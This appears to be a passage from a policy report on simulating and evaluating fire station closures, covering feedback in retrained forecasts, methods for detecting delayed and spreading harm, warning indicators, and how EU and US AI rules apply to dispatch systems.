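| 1 | 95 | 99 | 104 |
| 5 | 77 | 94 | 124 |
| 10 | 59 | 88 | 156 |
| 20 | 34 | 76 | 275 |

If both stations close in East, damage nearly triples in 20 years, but the second engine's drive time grows by only 12 seconds after the first year. A simulation that replayed past calls would show no growth in either. If the model lets damage spread but leaves out the extra calls, it gives 230 damaged buildings, while halving *q* gives 92. The city would therefore learn more from studying how damage spreads than from refining its estimate of calls to empty buildings.

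### What FairSense adds

A real simulation would also vary the weather, fires and repairs at random, and have more unknowns. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for handling both. The method was designed to find unfairness that develops after a machine learning system goes into use, but it would work for station closures too.

The user lists the settings the designers control, such as the choice of model, and the features of the outside world they are unsure about. FairSense simulates each combination repeatedly, scoring each run by how much unfairness rises above its starting level, either on average or at its worst. It keeps adding runs until

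1.96 × standard deviation / (mean × √*m*) < 0.05

where *m* is the number of runs and the mean and standard deviation are those of the scores. If the scores typically differ from their mean by a fifth of it, 62 runs are enough. If they differ by half, it takes 385.

Trying every combination of settings soon becomes too slow. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones can include every pair of values for any two settings. FairSense then fits a regression to the results to find how much of the variation each setting explains, alone and in pairs.

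In the policing test, the software sent patrols to 50 predicted hot spots a day. The average difference between districts in their share of hot spots rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the simulation. The share of crimes police discovered outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in unfairness, while the share discovered inside them explained about 5%. Testing 35 of the 105 combinations produced the same ranking in 40 hours instead of 119.

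In each of the other two tests, one setting also explained most of the variation. In a simulation of opioid risk scores, the type of machine learning model explained 97%. In a simulation of bank lending, the lending policy explained 77%, and the policy that maximized the bank's returns was fairer in the long run than one designed to treat two racial groups equally.

These percentages depend partly on the ranges that the researchers chose. They varied discovery outside the hot spots from 20% to 50%, but discovery inside them only from 80% to 100%. A setting that hardly varies cannot explain much of the variation in the results, so if the fictional city tested *q* only between 0 and 0.1, FairSense would rank it as unimportant.

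### A stable forecast can still be wrong

The city might also divide its engines between districts using a forecast that it retrains every year on new records. After a few years the forecast may stop changing, which looks like success.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. It calls a model performatively stable if it does not change when retrained on the data that result from its own use, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once its effect on the data is included. Retraining can lead to a stable model that is not optimal.

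Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple version of the process:

next forecast = underlying signal + *b* × current forecast

Here *b* is the strength of the feedback. Suppose crews also record hazards they notice near their stations, so a district with more engines has more incidents on file. Two districts have the same underlying signal of 50 incidents, but *b* is 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Their forecasts settle at 125 and 62.5 incidents, respectively. Retraining will never correct this difference, and the first district will keep getting twice as many engines for the same need.

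Retraining can make a model worse each time. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which the stable model, the one retraining settles on, is the worst one possible. With one choice of numbers, each retraining multiplies the model's setting by 0.6, and its loss is −0.1 times the square of that setting. If the setting starts at 1, the loss rises from −0.1 to −0.036 to −0.013, towards its maximum of zero. The example is artificial, but it shows that a settled forecast is not necessarily a good one.

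Retraining does not always make a forecast settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast of at least one half makes the outcome 0 and a lower one makes it 1, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Patrols would alternate in the same way if officers prevented all crime wherever they were sent and each forecast used only the latest records.

Hardt shows how to estimate *b* from two rounds of retraining. If the first district's forecasts are 100, 110 and 116, the changes are 10 and 6, so *b* is 6/10, or 0.6. A ratio above 1 would be a sign that the forecasts will keep changing by larger amounts each round. A city could try this in a small pilot, but the ratio is unreliable if something else, such as a cold winter, affects the forecasts between rounds.

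### Where recovery turns into growth

The most important result for the closures is the value of *q* above which damage grows rather than shrinks. This threshold depends on how quickly owners repair buildings, so the table gives it for three repair rates. The figures are for whichever area reaches its threshold first. West's housing is sounder, and each damaged building there damages only 0.1 others a year before any closure.

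| Share of damaged buildings repaired each year | Both closed in East | One closed in each | Both closed in West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

The outcome also depends on how many buildings are damaged at the start. Suppose *q* is 1, owners repair 25% a year and both closures are in East. Damage that starts at 100 buildings slowly shrinks, but at 200 the extra calls keep enough engines busy for it to grow. Closures that were safe when few buildings were damaged could therefore be dangerous after a year that left many more damaged.

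RAND's 1977 estimate of about 5% more serious fires per extra mile gives a rough idea of *q*. Closing both stations in East adds a quarter of a mile to the first engine's journey. If damage spreads in proportion to serious fires, *q* is only about 0.06, far too low for growth at any repair rate in the table. But if the 5% means five percentage points, and one fire in 20 is serious to begin with, *q* is about 1.1, which is right at the threshold for growth when the repair rate is 25%. Neither value of *q* includes the effect of the second engine's drive becoming 23% longer.

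### A bad evening

The city also needs to test what happens when several things go wrong at once. With ten engines, a doubling of calls would leave four free on average, and a warehouse fire needing four engines would leave three free on an ordinary evening. The plan passes both tests, but if a storm doubled calls on the night of the fire, no engine would be free. With twelve engines, two would be free. This result is the same whichever two stations close.

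Planners should also count how many engines reach each fire, because busy districts often get fewer units per alarm, as Ignall and Urbach noted in *The Relationship between Fire-Fighting Unit Availability and the Number of Units Dispatched* (1975). They should then test the plan against failures a storm could cause, such as blocked roads, a broken radio link or a neighbouring town with no engines to lend.

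Replaying the city's worst recorded nights, as RAND's *Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* could already do, is a good start, but it requires good records. York University's *Developing a Fire Response Simulation Test Bench* (2018) reports that researchers had planned to use Canada's national fire database but found too many blanks and inconsistencies in it. Fires were also a very small share of the incidents that crews attended, so a simulation based on fires alone would have missed most of what keeps engines busy. The researchers used records from one Ontario city instead.

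### Which closure can the city undo?

If two options have similar effects, the one that is easier to reverse is better. If a city closes a station only during its quietest hours, it can reopen it by changing the rota. Moving the engine elsewhere but keeping the building takes longer to undo, because the city may have to hire and train a crew. Selling the building can make the closure permanent.

*Emergent Dynamical Spatial Boundaries in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) estimates that a typical American ambulance station costs $2–5 million to build and $1–2 million a year to run. If fire stations cost about the same, replacing one would use up one to five years of the savings from closing it. Selling a closed station early is therefore unwise unless the site is very valuable. An unsold station should still be reused, because violent crime in London rose mainly around closed police stations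 that nobody had reused.

Reopening a station repairs the damage only slowly. In the simulation with *q* at 2 and both stations in East closed, the damage takes between four and five years to return to its starting level if the stations reopen after five years, and just over nine if they reopen after ten. The city should therefore set a date for reviewing the closure before it sells anything or lets the crews go.

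### Can such a model show anything?

The firefighters' union could set *q* at 2 and predict that East will burn, while the budget office could set it at 0.06 and predict no lasting damage. Both could cite a reason for their choice, and nobody can refute either from existing data. If the prediction depends on a number the user picks, the model may only make the user's existing opinion look like the result of a calculation.

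She and her colleagues reply that an analyst does not need an accurate model of the world to find out which uncertainties matter. This is true of the simulation of East, which shows that *q* and the repair rate are worth measuring. But until someone has measured them, the simulation can't show whether closing both stations there is safe.

Some decisions hold up under several rival models. If service has no effect on how damage spreads, as might be true of professional arson for insurance money, *q* is 0 and only the direct harm matters. Closing one station in each area is then best, but closing both in West adds only one second to the average drive. If late crews do make damage spread, closing both in West leaves East's protection intact and could prevent a great deal of damage.

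The apparently robust plan also makes people in West wait 45 seconds longer for the first engine and 67 seconds longer for the second. Its safety also depends on West's housing being sound. If each damaged building there damaged 0.15 others a year instead of 0.1, the threshold for *q* at a 25% repair rate would fall from 4.6 to 2.1. That is below the 2.7 for closing one station in each area, so the plan would be the riskier of the two. Rival models can also share an omission. All of these models keep East's engines in East, although in a real city they would cover for West.

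Agreement between models is also weak evidence, for the same reason. She and her colleagues did not compare their simulations with real events, which they say would be very difficult and ethically questionable. They point out that their policing results agree with the urn model of Ensign and colleagues. According to UFOA, New York's critics complained that RAND had validated its formulas only against a simulation, and the same complaint applies here.

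Some cuts can still be justified. At the station costs above, keeping both stations open costs $2–4 million a year. Closing them would directly cause about 0.3 to 0.4 deaths a year. The British toolkit values preventing a death at about £1.6 million in 2009 prices, which puts the direct harm at roughly £0.5–0.7 million a year. If the city could save more than one life every two or three years by spending the money on something else, keeping the stations open would lead to more deaths than closing them, unless the closures also set off wider damage.

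A ban on any change that might start a feedback loop would also block improvements. *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes* estimated that sending fire crews as well as ambulances to cardiac arrests in Stockholm County would raise the number of survivors from 26 to 42 a year. The extra calls would also make fire engines busier, so a city that required proof of no knock-on harm would have to reject the policy, and an estimated 16 more people would die each year.

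## Detecting delayed and spreading harm after a change

A city that closes a station or installs new dispatch software will usually compare the year after the change with the year before. This comparison works for harm that is frequent, appears quickly and stays in one place, but it can miss harm from a cascade, which may take years to appear, start with a few bad fires and end up in another district.

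### Too few deaths to count

Suppose a district normally has two fire deaths a year, and a closure raises the underlying rate by 25%, to 2.5. If *a* is the usual number of deaths a year and *b* is the number after the rise, the standard formula for distinguishing such a rise from chance gives:

years of data needed on each side of the change = 7.85 × (*a* + *b*) / (*b* − *a*)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% chance of finding a change when there is none, and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real change of this size. The city would need 141 years of data before the closure and another 141 after it. Even if the closure doubled the death rate, the city would need about 12 years of data on each side.

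Counting deaths across the whole city makes local harm even harder to find. If the city normally has 38 deaths a year, one extra death every two years in one district would take about 2,400 years to detect in the citywide total.

Common events are much more useful than rare ones for detecting harm. If a district normally has 200 building fires a year, detecting a 25% rise takes about 17 months of data from before the change and the same amount from after it. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because fires cluster in cold weather.

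### When residents move away

The count of even a common event can be misleading if the people at risk move away. Suppose a district has 10,000 residents and 50 home fires a year, or five per 1,000 people. After a closure, the risk rises to six per 1,000, and 2,000 people move to the next district. The 8,000 who stay have 48 fires a year, so the count falls by two even though the risk to each person has risen by a fifth.

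Dividing fires by population corrects the district's figure but does not show what happens to the people who left. If they crowd into old flats in the next district and fires increase there, an evaluation of the first district will not include those fires. If the evaluation also uses the next district as the comparison area, the extra fires will make the closure look safer.

### A map of six districts

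The table shows an invented city with six districts in a row, A to F. The city closes the fire station in A. Building fires were already falling, and without the closure every district would have gone from 100 a year to 90 and stayed there. The closure affects A most, then B and C. By the fifth year, families displaced from A have also crowded into F because rents are low there.

| Building fires a year | A | B | C | D | E | F |
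|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 110 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Year 5 | 110 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 105 |

The closure causes 20 extra fires in district A in the first year. A before-and-after comparison shows only 10, because it does not account for the general decline in fires. Difference-in-differences with district B as the comparison also gives 10, because the closure also increased fires in district B. Using all five other districts as the comparison gives 17.

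*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that the error from using affected neighbours as a comparison group always runs in the opposite direction to the spillover. The comparison hides part of a policy's harm if the neighbours were harmed too, and part of its benefit if they also benefited. Butts thinks this could explain why two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US programme that drew businesses to poor neighbourhoods, disagreed. One compared the zones with distant areas whose applications had failed and found that poverty fell significantly. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect.

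Butts's remedy is to sort the surrounding areas into rings by distance and estimate a separate effect for each, using only areas beyond the outermost ring as the comparison. In the first year, with D, E and F as the comparison, this correctly gives 20 extra fires in A, ten in B and five in C. The evaluator has to assume a maximum distance the effect can reach, but does not need to know how it fades with distance. If the evaluator had set that limit between B and C, the estimate for A would be about 19, so a small mistake in the limit changes the estimate only slightly. Setting the limit very far out leaves few comparison areas and makes the estimates imprecise.

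By year 5 the assumption no longer holds, because the families went to F. Fires in D, E and F have fallen by an average of only five, so the ring method gives 15 extra fires in A, five in B and none in C. The estimated total has dropped from 35 to 20, while the true total has risen from 35 to 50. A city relying on this method would conclude that the harm was wearing off.

### Changing districts in stages or at random

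A city that plans a change in several districts can make it one district at a time and compare the districts that have changed with those still waiting. The comparison is reliable only if the order doesn't depend on how the districts were already doing. If the city starts with districts where fires are falling fastest, the change will look safer than it is. Butts also extends the ring method to staggered changes by leaving out waiting districts that are close enough to a changed one to be affected.

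Staggering the change also limits how long the city can compare changed and unchanged districts. If it changes four districts one at a time, a year apart, the longest possible comparison is three years. Harm that takes five years to appear would begin after every district had changed. To detect it, the city would have to keep at least one district unchanged for more than five years.

Another design randomly assigns whole districts to change or stay the same, so that engines and residents mostly stay within one kind of area. It assumes that spillovers occur within groups but not between them, an assumption that Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, trace to a 2006 paper by Sobel. In a later version, the city first decides at random which districts will change many of their neighbourhoods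 and which only a few, and then picks the neighbourhoods. Comparing unchanged neighbourhoods in the two kinds of district measures the spillover directly.

Fire engines cross district borders and families move, so a change in one district can affect results in another. Larger districts reduce both problems but leave fewer districts to compare. For example, there are only 20 ways to choose three districts out of six, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. Whole cities would make better groups because few engines travel between them, but mayors are unlikely to let a researcher choose at random which cities lose stations.

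### Switching back and forth

Dispatch rules are easier to test than closures because a city can switch them on and off. It could randomly assign rule X to some weeks and rule Y to others, then compare response times. Both rules would be tested with the same streets, crews and hospitals. The design assumes that the effects of one period end before the next begins. Ambulances still busy at the changeover violate this assumption slightly, but excluding the first few hours of each period from the analysis largely solves the problem.

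Alternating between two rules to compare them assumes that each rule's effects appear while it is in use, which isn't true of slow damage. Suppose rule X leaves one more badly burned building each week than rule Y, and a city alternates between them for two years, using each half the time. Rule X will leave 52 extra damaged buildings. If each has one further fire a year, that adds about 52 later fires during the trial, but roughly half of them happen in weeks when Y is in use. The comparison will show the 52 damaged buildings, if anyone records them, but not the later fires, because these add about equally to both rules' totals. The Los Angeles patrol trial, which alternated between maps by day, had the same limitation.

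A switching trial is a good way to test whether a dispatch rule overloads crews within hours, but it cannot detect whether the rule gradually harms a neighbourhood.

### Modelling the links between places

Spatial models try to estimate the spread itself. A simple one for the number of fires *y* in district *i* is:

*y*ᵢ = ρ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ + τ*D*ᵢ + other influences

*D*ᵢ is 1 if district *i*'s service changed and 0 otherwise, and τ is the direct effect of that change. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ measures how closely district *j* is linked to district *i*, and ρ measures how strongly fires in linked districts are correlated.

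The evaluator has to choose the weights, usually from a map. If the weights link only bordering districts, the model treats the extra fires in F as unrelated to the closure in A. Weights based on where families moved would be better, but the closure itself may affect where they move. A recession that hits neighbouring districts together will also make ρ positive, even if no fire led to another.

Celli and colleagues tested what happens when an evaluator is wrong about where a change's effects spread. In their simulation of US counties, effects spread between counties that shared a border, but the evaluator classified counties by whether their centres were within 30 or 60 kilometres of a changed county. As a result, some affected counties ended up in the comparison group, which was meant to include only unaffected ones.

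### Forecasting what would have happened

Sometimes there is no unaffected group to compare against. Facchetti points out that when London closed police stations, the closures changed every block's distance to its nearest station, the number of officers there, or both. Celli and colleagues raise the same problem with the extra police protection in Buenos Aires after the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre. The police might have deterred car theft in nearby streets or pushed it there, so it is hard to tell which streets they did not affect.

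The alternative is to forecast each area's figures from its own past and compare the forecast with what happened. In the six-district city, a correct forecast would be 90 fires in each district, or 540 in all. The actual total in year 5 is 590, so the method finds all 50 extra fires, including those in F, and analysts can use it without knowing how the harm spread.

This method needs a good forecast. If the city had expected 95 fires per district instead of 90, it would find only 20 extra fires. Celli and colleagues consider forecasts more credible in the short term, since a recession or a new housing law can make an old forecast useless. That is a serious drawback when the harm takes five years to appear.

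A city should probably use both rings and a forecast. In year 5, the evaluators find 20 extra fires with the rings and 50 with the forecast. The gap could mean that harm had spread to F or that the forecast was bad, so the evaluators would have reason to check where the unexpected fires were.

### Early signs of a cascade

Waiting five years for a complete evaluation is dangerous if damage is growing, so the city also needs indicators that change earlier. The table lists seven, each linked to a particular step in a possible cascade.

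| Step in the cascade | Indicator | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews become scarce | Hours with no free unit in the district | A heatwave or delays at hospitals |
| Fires outgrow the first crews | Share of building fires that need extra alarms | New rules on how many units to send |
| Damage leads to more fires | Repeat fires at the same address or next door | One active arsonist |
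| Owners give up on buildings | Vacant homes | Falling rents or a recession |
| Insurers withdraw | Cancelled or refused policies | An insurer leaving the whole region |
| Families leave | Pupils changing schools during the year | A school closure |
| Residents stop asking for help | Gap between crime in surveys and crime reported to police | A new reporting website |

The order in which these measures change helps to separate the explanations. If a station closure is causing the damage, hours without a free unit and large fires should increase before vacancies do, starting in the areas the closed station served. If vacancies increase first, falling rents are a more likely cause. Increases in insurance cover matter as well as decreases, because policies worth more than the building can encourage arson, as critics say they did in New York.

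How the city defines an indicator also matters. Wallace and Wallace used their six-engine definition of a large fire because New York's own labels were too vague; an "all hands" fire could involve anything from three engines to nine. In Manhattan, the number of building fires fell between 2005 and 2020 while the number of large ones rose by 11%, so the total alone would have suggested an improvement. But the number of engines assigned depends partly on dispatch policy, so the city should also record how far each fire had spread when the first crew arrived and when crews put it out.

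The data have to be recent. The dispatch records that the Wallaces used in 2023 ended in mid-2021. Annual warnings based on that public file would have come at least two years late.

Crime reporting is a useful indicator because a fall in recorded crime can be a symptom of worse service. Facchetti estimates that London's station closures lowered victims' chance of reporting a crime by about 2%, from a baseline of 37%. Most local surveys could not detect a fall that small, so a city would need a large survey or several years of answers. For fires, a city could similarly ask residents about small fires they had put out without calling anyone.

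### False alarms and stop rules

Seven indicators in six districts give 42 figures to check each year. If the city sets each limit so that a figure will cross it by chance 5% of the time, it should expect about two false alarms a year, and officials will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Higher alarm limits reduce false alarms but miss more real harm. For example, an indicator that normally averages 100 events a year might rise to an average of 125. A limit of about 116 gives the usual 5% false alarm rate and has a 78% chance of detecting the rise in any one year. A limit of about 131 would produce only one false alarm in 24 years across all 42 figures, but would have only a 30% chance of detecting the rise in any one year.

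As a compromise, the city could investigate after one year above the lower limit and restore service after a second year in a row. Chance alone would cause an unnecessary restoration about once a decade, and the city would have a 61% chance of acting on the real rise by the end of the second year. These figures assume that chance variations are unrelated. A hard winter could push several indicators over their limits together, so the city would still need to compare its results with those of other cities.

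The city should write down these limits and the baseline years before the change. Otherwise, the fire department's critics and defenders could each pick the starting year that suits them and still quote correct figures. Large fires in the Bronx rose by 24% between 2005 and 2020, but by 46% from their low point in 2008. In Manhattan, they rose by 11% from 2005 and by 44% from 2009.

Crossing a limit doesn't prove that the closure caused the problem, but the city can still have good reason to restore the service. If a recession has slowed repairs and pushed damage over Wallace's threshold, better fire protection can bring damage back below it. A budget office could still object that grants for repairs might do more good for the same money, so the investigation in the first year should compare the two.

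The city must also be physically able to restore service, which can be slow even if it still has the station building. Oakland allowed at least three months to reopen stations that had been closed for about two months. A reserve engine that other stations regularly borrow is not a reliable reserve, because they will probably need it at the same time, when demand is high.

An ambulance station costs an estimated $1–2 million a year, so a false alarm that reopened one for six months would cost $0.5–1 million. That is a large sum for a small city, but it is easier to justify where housing is crowded and already damaged than in a district like New Haven's, with plenty of spare crews and sound houses nearby.

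If the indicators improve after the station reopens, that is some evidence that the closure caused the harm. The closure may still have been the cause if they don't improve, since damaged buildings can take years to repair.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for the high-risk uses of AI listed in its Annex III, which include evaluating emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, and deciding which calls come first. Lawmakers postponed these rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Older systems used by public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems*.

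One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The others were still in development.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest that a wildfire system that recommends where to send staff would be high-risk. A system that only supplies weather intelligence for placing firefighters in advance would be exempt if human analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. A general forecast of floods or fires would fall outside Annex III.

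This leaves two large gaps. Under the draft, the police entries on assessing and profiling people do not cover the mapping of places, so they probably would not apply to a patrol forecast like PredPol's. Such a forecast might still count as a dispatch system if it were meant to send police to emergencies, but routine patrol does not obviously qualify. The list also omits long-term decisions about stations, so a model like the one New York used to choose closures would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, although its effects could last much longer than those of any single dispatch.

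For dispatch systems covered by the EU AI Act, the legal definition of a serious incident is broad enough to include delayed and spreading harm. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious injury or serious damage to property, among other harms. A fatal fire in the next district five years later could qualify if the system indirectly led to it.

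Delayed harm is hard to report because someone must first connect it to the system. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the system's provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the two, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may have no access to school or housing records, and it has little incentive to search them for evidence against its own product. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep its automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. A city that deleted them after six months could not work out years later which engines the software had sent.

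Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems that keep learning in use to be designed to limit the risk that biased outputs will distort their later inputs. This would help with a dispatch program that retrains on its own records, but not with a burned building that leads to fires next door, because the records of those fires would be accurate.

The monitoring rules offer the best chance of catching delayed harm. Providers must base their monitoring on a written plan, and under the amended Act, published by EUR-Lex, the Commission must issue guidance and a template for that plan by September 2, 2027. The Commission could use the template to ask for results in neighbouring districts and several years of follow-up. National authorities can also order changes to a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

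Residents have weaker tools. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the national authority, but only people subject to a decision that the system influenced have a right to an explanation. A tenant whose building burned because the fire engine was at another fire might have trouble showing that they were subject to such a decision.

### American rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. It lists emergency services among the areas where AI may be high-impact. But cities and counties run most American fire departments, ambulance services and police forces. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, so it would not require New York or Oakland to look for harm after closing a station.

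New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to list each year the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that materially affect the public, with each tool's purpose and the kind of data it uses. A researcher could learn from this list that the fire department was using a siting model, but the law does not require the department to measure what happened after a closure, in that district or neighboring ones. The list is still useful, because the Wallaces had to obtain the New York City-Rand Institute's reports before they could criticize its models.

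Wallace and Wallace want cities to assess the effects of major service changes beforehand, as developers have had to do for environmental damage since the 1970s. They say New York never did this properly for the 1970s cuts or for its later decision to send fire crews to medical emergencies. An assessment would be useful, but it would rely on the same uncertain estimates as any other forecast, so it should include a plan for checking the forecast.

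A city could put that plan into the ordinance that approves the closure. The ordinance could name an outside evaluator, such as the city auditor, with access to fire, housing and school records, and require the city to keep dispatch logs for at least ten years. Each year, the evaluator would publish the indicators for every district, not only the one that lost its station. The fire department should supply the data but not be the sole judge of the results, since it may have chosen the closure. The firefighters' union also has an interest in the results, so the department and the union should both be able to check the evaluator's figures.
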